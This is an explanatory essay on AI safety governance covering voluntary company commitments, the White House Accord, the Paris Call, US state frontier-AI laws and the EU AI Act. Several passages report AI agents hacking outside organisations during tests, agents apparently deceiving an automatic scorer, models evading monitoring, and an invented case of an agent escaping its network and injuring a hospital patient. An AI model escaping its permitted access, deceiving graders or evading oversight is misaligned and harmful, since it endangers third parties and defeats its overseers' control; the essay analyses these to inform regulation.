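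Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which suggests that the companies could also have read them differently in good faith.

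The companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their voluntary commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers had made commitments closer to what they were already doing.

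The results for individual indicators show which promises companies found easiest to document.

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the dangers that the commitments list | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
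| Give trust and safety teams real resources or authority | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps market the model. Protecting model weights brings less publicity, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment, where the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Companies did best on identifying AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many got full marks because they had no models that generate either. The eight companies that did have such models averaged 84%.

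A company could keep all its promises and still score only 50% if it publicly documented half of them. Except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and those with good security may have sensible reasons to keep the details secret. A high score can also be misleading, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

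The scores also cannot be used to tell whether the promises changed anything, because there is no record of what the companies would have done without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them. They also recommend that commitments suit each company's business, since a firm that mostly uses other companies' models, for instance, has few model weights to protect. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they have done for each commitment.

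### The Seoul commitments and company ratings

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

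Anyone can check whether a company published a document on time. The twenty signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so eight signatories still had not published one. xAI published only a draft in February, said it would revise it within three months, missed that date and released a finished version in August.

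Other promises made in Seoul are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a report on the model's safety tests, explaining that the release was "experimental". That August, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise to be open about testing, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A company that can postpone its report by calling a release experimental can let millions of people use a model before anyone outside the company has read about the risks.

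The promise to stop also depends on thresholds the company sets itself, which competition can affect. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. This is partly reasonable, since one company's safeguards may achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same rule, the least careful developer can lead all of them to lower their standards.

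The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 open letter, rates companies' safety practices, whether or not the companies promised them. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for humanity. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and a panel with other views might have graded more generously. The ranking is more persuasive than the grades because it resembles the one Wang and colleagues found with a different method.

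### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", known as the White House Accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

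The Accord is less than 400 words long. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow its intentions, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not break into computer systems "in unintended ways".
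2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and sees that the company responds.

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so the Accord's wording applies to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did the damage during internal tests. The 2023 promises to test models fitted such incidents poorly because they concentrated on what companies should do before a public release.

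The September text set no dates. In early December, the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

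These dates are useful because journalists can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined anything. It is also awkward that the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably use. An auditor hired early might help to improve those standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

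Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a team of specialists with full access for six months, while another could hire a firm that had helped to design its controls and ask it to review only a small part of them, and both would meet the commitment. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties and clear statements of what each assessment left out. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from such rules, but the gap in the Accord's text is clear.

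Companies face no consequences for ignoring the Accord, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reported Musk as saying that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told the same news service that an audit would not prevent incidents and asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. But he also thought that companies could not simply ignore such codes while demands for regulation were growing.

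The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, offers a more favourable view. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered.

Government checks may not be public either. In September, a coalition asked the White House to publish its separate framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on legislation.

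### The Paris Call

France published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the signers promised to have ways to shut down AI systems, to share alerts about serious incidents and to arrange outside testing "where appropriate". The Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

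The opening paragraphs of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) give as much weight to adopting AI as to controlling it. They describe AI as an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and state that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is true, but a document that makes everybody responsible needs to specify who does what, or each signer can wait for the others to act.

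The phrase "where appropriate" may be reasonable, since a company that corrects a spelling mistake in a chatbot's instructions should not have to call in outside testers. But it also lets a company decide that testing a powerful new model would be inappropriate because a rival is about to release one. A more precise text could require outside tests for every model above a certain level of capability and leave other cases to the company's judgement. Participants in President Emmanuel Macron's AI talks in Paris appear to have wanted something firmer, since Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that they backed independent public assessments of advanced models and accountability for developers.

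| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Six American companies | Six countries and ten companies |
| To do what? | Form a safety team, hire an auditor, set minimum standards and have the board oversee them, with dates in December and January | Share alerts about serious incidents, have ways to shut systems down, and arrange outside tests "where appropriate", with no dates |
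| What evidence? | The auditor's appointment; no duty to publish the findings | Alerts that signers share, and any test results that they publish |
| Who checks? | An auditor whom the company chooses, and a committee of its own board | Outside testers, where the signer thinks them appropriate |
| What consequence? | None stated | None beyond bad publicity |

The Accord is easier to check because it has dates and a short list of companies, but the Call has a wider reach. An alert shared between countries could help victims whom an American company's auditor would never meet. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have signed both. If they spent a month on outside tests considered appropriate under the Call, Google and Meta could use that month to catch up.

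### A trigger that a company sets itself

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its public share offering, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based that conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

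A trigger of this kind needs a measure, a level, a consequence and someone to decide when the company has reached that level. The measure is especially difficult here. METR's estimate, published five days before the filing, was close to 2 but had a wide range. If the threshold were exactly 2, a company that wanted to continue as usual could cite the lower end of that range and a critic the upper end.

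Anthropic's policy reduces this problem because the threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. The company can therefore make the declaration before the measurements are conclusive, as it did in November. The declaration appeared in a document for which American law makes companies liable to investors for important omissions or misstatements. That liability may have encouraged candour and so helped to enforce a promise about safety.

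A company that sets a threshold can also move it or change what it does when the threshold is reached. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the company could make changes without the agreement of anyone outside it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy could propose changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose some of its directors.

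In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this sort of reasoning.

Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next training run anyway. A company can therefore abandon precautions it promised and still take others it never promised. The public had no way to enforce either kind. To make its threshold more credible, a company could promise ninety days' notice before weakening it and ask an independent evaluator to publish an opinion on the change during that time. The company could still break that promise, but the public would be likely to notice.

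### Ethics washing and the case for soft law

"Ethics washing" means using statements about ethics to look responsible and avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 against his own group, the 52 experts the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI. He had been asked to help draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He said that industry representatives objected, and that the final text replaced the red lines with milder "critical concerns".

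Brent Mittelstadt, who studies the ethics of data and AI at Oxford, made a more general argument the same year in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI*. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but he identified four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- Doctors and patients share a basic aim, the patient's health, whereas a developer's duty to its shareholders may conflict with its users' interests.
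- Medicine has a long professional history, from which doctors have learned what good conduct looks like.
- Hospitals have tested methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees.
- A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

The last difference matters most for enforcement. A regulator can stop a doctor who endangers patients from working at any other hospital, but an engineer who skips a safety test might still be able to work for a competitor. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles may hide deep disagreement about what they mean, and that the difficult work begins after the principles have been agreed.

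A 2021 survey by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant covered 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019. Only about 31% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The survey is now dated, and some of those mechanisms were internal, such as a committee or a training course. But it supports the complaint that most organisations writing principles had not explained how anyone would put them into practice.

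Defenders of soft law value its informality and flexibility, which its critics distrust. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, points out that soft law avoids the hearings and other formal steps that binding rules require, and can keep evolving. R Street (2023), a think tank with a similar outlook, argues that people will need trial and error to find good ways of keeping AI in line with human values. On this view, a single set of rules imposed from above would lock in early mistakes. The Accord's companies agreed to hire auditors within 93 days of signing, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time. If the auditors turn out to need different access or skills, the companies can change the arrangement at their next meeting.

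Companies can easily revise voluntary commitments, which helps when they learn something new but does harm when they only want to avoid the expense of keeping a promise. Outsiders can more easily tell which is happening if a company explains each change and publishes the evidence for it. Google removed its pledge on weapons without having found that such weapons were safer than it had thought. Changing a safety test because models had learned to recognise the old one would be much easier to defend.

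Soft law can also shape later legislation. Coglianese (2022) points out that lawmakers can make a voluntary code binding by referring to it in legislation. This happened, in part, to the European guidelines that Metzinger attacked. Their seven requirements, including human oversight and transparency, influenced the AI Act. The Act also prohibits some kinds of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, which the group had refused to adopt five years earlier. Another of his red lines did not become law because the Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

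The Accord's signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn their four layers into law "over time". Until then, they and their lobbyists can oppose any particular bill. Critics fear that legislators will put off acting because a voluntary scheme seems to be working, when the only evidence for this may be the scheme's own reports.

A voluntary code may matter in court even without a new statute. Coglianese notes that such codes interact with tort law, under which people sue over harm that others cause them. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's records, and its developer had signed the Accord but never let its auditor examine the monitoring, the hospital's lawyers could use the Accord as evidence of the precautions a careful developer takes. A judge or jury would still have to decide whether the developer was negligent.

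## How principles become legal duties

A judge who used the White House Accord as evidence of proper care would have to work out what it required of the developer. A statute can specify most of those requirements in advance. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that turn parts of the AI principles into duties, although some do not apply yet.

### Six steps

Few people would dispute that AI companies should be open about dangerous failures. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes six steps to make that aim enforceable:

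1. Name who is bound. The duty falls on anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations.
2. Fix a trigger. Here it is a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.
3. State the act and the deadline. The developer must report the incident to a state office within 72 hours.
4. Require evidence. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe in plain words what happened.
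5. Appoint an enforcer. A new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews the reports, and the state's attorney general can sue.
6. Set a penalty. It is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Ten thousand chips, each making a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26.

Every developer above that limit must report incidents, but the $1 million penalty applies only to "large" developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that trained such a model with investors' money would have to report an incident, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. The laws in California and Illinois have the same gap.

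### Four laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect first, in January 2026. New York then amended RAISE to match it more closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeats much of the same wording. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

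The EU's AI Act is much broader than the state laws. It bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and requires notices and labels. The table covers only the Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models, because those rules apply to the same companies as the state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
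| Who is bound? | Developers of models with the potential for widespread harm, presumed above 10^25 calculations | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What triggers a duty? | Putting a model on the EU market; a serious incident | Releasing a model; a critical safety incident | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
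| When must they report an incident? | "Without undue delay" | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened |
| What evidence? | Technical documents, model tests and risk assessments | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a registration statement | As in New York, plus an independent auditor's report |
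| Who enforces? | The European AI Office, part of the Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general, with the new state office | The attorney general, with the state's emergency agency |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
| When does it apply? | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

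All three state laws require a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This turns promises that companies made voluntarily in Seoul into legal duties. A company that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But the company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it can meet these requirements with a weak framework.

Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. These terms address some of Desai's complaints about the White House Accord. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows the law and its own framework, so a developer with low standards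 could pass.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, while New York's law does not. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 contains the same three requirements, although the article says Illinois goes further than California by imposing them.

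### The EU's new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 and added two bans. Older guides to the Act therefore give the wrong dates for the high-risk rules.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including some social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
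| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those developers; the notices and labels in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks from generators that were on the market before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education |
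| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026 but will take effect 16 months late, and those for products will be 12 months late. Until December 2027, no bank or employer has to meet the human oversight requirements in Article 14 or carry out the impact assessment in Article 27. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for that assessment in November 2026.

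The timetable also gives companies a reason to rush. A high-risk system in use before its deadline is exempt from the rules unless its design later changes significantly, though this exemption doesn't cover systems meant for public authorities. A lender that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without the safeguards required of a competitor that launches in January 2028.

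### Which principles became duties

Transparency is the principle that all four laws turn into a duty, though they differ over who receives the information. The state laws require public frameworks and model reports but keep incident reports and assessments of internal risks confidential. EU law requires more documents for regulators than for the public, and separately requires notices for users.

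Only the EU makes human oversight a full legal duty, and that duty will apply only to high-risk systems, starting in December 2027. The state laws come closest by requiring a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. The developer must describe how it manages this risk and then follow that description. None of the three laws requires that a person be able to stop the model.

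No legislature required AI to benefit society. Article 27 and the bans in the EU's AI Act address only harm. SB 53 cites possible advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science as reasons for careful regulation, but doesn't require any company to pursue them. It also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for research that benefits the public, though that part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it. Funding a useful project may well be easier than requiring companies to benefit society, since a legislature can check whether the state built the cluster.

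### An invented incident

Suppose a company called Northlight has revenue of $20 billion a year and uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. On 1 March 2027, an agent running on that model leaves its permitted network and breaks into a hospital's computers. It alters some files, and a wrong drug dose injures a patient. Northlight's staff do not link the agent to the hospital breach until 24 March.

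This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so it counts as a critical safety incident in all three states. The deadline depends on the state and on when Northlight notices it.

| | If Northlight notices on 1 March | If Northlight notices on 24 March |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois (72 hours) | 4 March | 27 March |
| California (15 days) | 16 March | 8 April |

The shorter limit brings the report forward by 12 days, which gives another hospital that much longer to protect itself if officials pass on a warning. The 72-hour limit is reasonable because the report need not contain a full explanation and the developer can amend it later. If the agent's changes still put patients at imminent risk, all three laws also require Northlight to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

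Slow detection adds 23 days before an incident is reported, nearly twice the 12 days added by California's longer limit. Northlight could obey New York's 72-hour rule and still report 11 days later than a company that noticed an incident immediately and used California's full 15 days. Such a detection delay is realistic, since OpenAI needed 54 days in the Hugging Face case.

None of the state laws sets a standard for how closely developers must monitor their models. But a framework must describe how the company identifies incidents, and a court could hold Northlight to that description. The attorney general could sue if Northlight had promised to investigate every security alert within a day and had ignored one on 2 March, but would have little basis for a suit if the company had promised only to monitor "as appropriate".

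If a nurse spots the wrong dose and nobody is hurt, most of the definition no longer applies, because it requires injury, death or a catastrophe that harms more than fifty people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent had deleted its logs, Northlight's lawyers could argue about whether this category applied. It is also unclear whether it covers the Hugging Face incident, since nobody was hurt and the agents seem to have been deceiving an automatic scorer more than the people at OpenAI.

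The hospital might learn very little. The state laws require Northlight to inform officials, not the victim, although other laws on data breaches may require it to notify the victim too. Northlight would not have to publish a report on the model either, because that duty begins when a developer offers a model to outsiders. The public would eventually see anonymous totals in the states' annual reports, the first of which are due on 1 January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

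The EU's AI Act might not apply, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before putting them on the market. If it does apply, Northlight must report a serious incident without undue delay. Under the Act's code of practice, which many large developers have signed, this means within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

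### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now also evaluate their models and restrict access to the EU market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office has since sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says that developers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU.

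In October, the EU was looking into incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. The same month, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the Commission's stronger powers, including fines, where necessary.

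Asking questions first is sensible, because a fine based on poor evidence could be overturned in court. But the EU has little capacity for anything more ambitious. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. National governments will enforce many of the high-risk rules, but by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be its contact point, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from "a corporate blog post".

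The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could help with the problem Benifei described, because an engineer may know about a breach weeks before the company mentions it on its blog.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI had written. Only the attorney general can take such a complaint to court, and no penalty is publicly known.

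State officials have taken much stronger action under older law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

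Those states could rely on existing laws against deception. SB 53 would not have helped them much, because it focuses on catastrophes. A chatbot that harms people in separate conversations might never reach the law's threshold of fifty people in "a single incident".

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed agencies to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration opposes. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* described New York's RAISE Act as the first major state AI law to pass in defiance of this pressure. Illinois passed a stricter law seven months later.

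An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law or a court strike it down. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In early December 2026, New York and Illinois were still due to begin applying their laws on 1 January, and New York had opened registration for large developers. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still discourage smaller states that cannot afford either.

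Companies that want a single national rule can reasonably object that fifty states might each set different tests, but the objection is weaker against these three laws, which share most of their definitions. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by reporting every incident to all three states within 72 hours. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers put the three states' combined share of the US AI market at about 40% and hope to create a national standard through state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the laws also reach far beyond state borders, because they cover any developer whose models people in those states can use.

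The state laws also allow federal standards to replace state requirements in some cases. California and New York can let developers follow an equally strict federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard includes independent audits.

One federal proposal would be much tougher than any of the three. On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reported. A violation lasting four days could bring a fine as large as New York's maximum for a first offence, and one lasting thirty days could bring a fine of $7.5 million. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless the senators reintroduce it. Schatz and Warner are Democrats, and their party will then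 control both chambers, but President Trump could veto the bill.

### Proposals for a global agreement

On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit in Manchester, where Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify an agreement. ABC News reported that Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had reached a "tipping point" and might escape human control.

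The EU is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk's Future of Life Institute newsletter cites a *Financial Times* report that the EU hopes President Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a deal easier. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Its name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers and coordinate regulators. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, but it gives them a regular place to compare risks.

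Most of the six steps would be difficult for a global agreement. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a duty that applied to its own companies. G20 declarations have no legal force, and a treaty would need ratification in each country, which can take years. Governments would also have to accept inspections of data centres, or trust one another's reports about what companies were training there. Guterres cannot complete the plan because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

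The Council of Europe's binding treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out national security and letting each country choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. A G20 agreement that made the same concessions would omit much of what worries Burnham.

A narrower agreement is more likely to succeed. Each country could name an agency to receive reports of serious AI incidents and promise to alert the others within 72 hours. Nobody would have to reveal how a model works or accept a limit on building one. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has pointed out that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Every government would therefore have some reason to join.

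### Are the laws too weak?

RAISE's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Large developers have annual revenue of more than $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of their revenue. For Northlight, it would be 0.005%, whereas the EU could fine the company up to $600 million.

The state penalties are small because legislators cut them. The original version of New York's RAISE Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the final amounts "modest". An analysis for the California State Assembly lists similar changes to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Legislators also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, which is why Northlight might not have to report the near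 miss.

Even the combined penalties for several violations would be small relative to Northlight's revenue. If it failed to report the incident, lied about its safeguards and ignored its own framework, New York might seek up to $7 million, or 0.035% of revenue, assuming a court counted the second and third as later violations. Defenders can argue more persuasively that a lawsuit forces a company to answer in public, and that a proven false statement could worry investors and customers far more than the fine.

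The EU can also turn a company's own promise into an obligation. When the AI Office investigates an AI system under its direct supervision, the company can offer commitments, and the office can make them binding. A company that breaks them faces a fine, plus daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. For Northlight, the maximum would be about $2.7 million a day. This keeps the flexibility of a voluntary commitment, because the company helps design the remedy, but adds a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

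Larger fines do not help if nobody can detect a violation. The open letter to EU leaders objects that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. With 36 staff, the evaluation unit could probably examine only a few models closely.

### Are they too costly?

The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because compliance had become more burdensome than it expected. The technical standards that set out how developers can comply were late, and so were many of the national bodies that would assess their systems. Making a small medical-device company pay consultants to guess what a missing standard will require would waste money without protecting any patients. But the delay also means that people such as job applicants will wait 16 months longer for safeguards against a faulty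 system.

The Omnibus also relaxed the rule on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The new duty is cheaper for a small firm to meet and much harder to enforce.

The cost of compliance is a weaker objection to the state laws. Most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A company can meet the duty to report on a new model by including the required information in the system card it would have published anyway.

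The burden is still uneven. If compliance costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above the threshold but 0.015% for Northlight. The smaller company could then save money in the first year by ignoring the law and paying the maximum fine of $1 million once. Raising the fine would remove that incentive, and simpler forms would reduce the burden on companies near the threshold.

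### Will they soon be out of date?

The laws use computing power to identify frontier models because officials can measure it before anyone knows what a model can do. As chips improve, however, more developers will pass the threshold of 10^26 calculations with models that are no longer among the most capable. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods may also let a developer build a dangerous model below the threshold.

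Legislators anticipated some of this. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year how the law defines frontier models and their developers, and recommend changes, which the legislature would still have to pass. New York's new office can consider further reporting requirements itself, and the European Commission can adjust its threshold without rewriting the Act. Companies must also review their safety frameworks every year.

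California's annual review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident. If a developer's agents break into another company without hurting anyone, the developer may therefore not have to report it, even if the department regularly updates the computing-power threshold.
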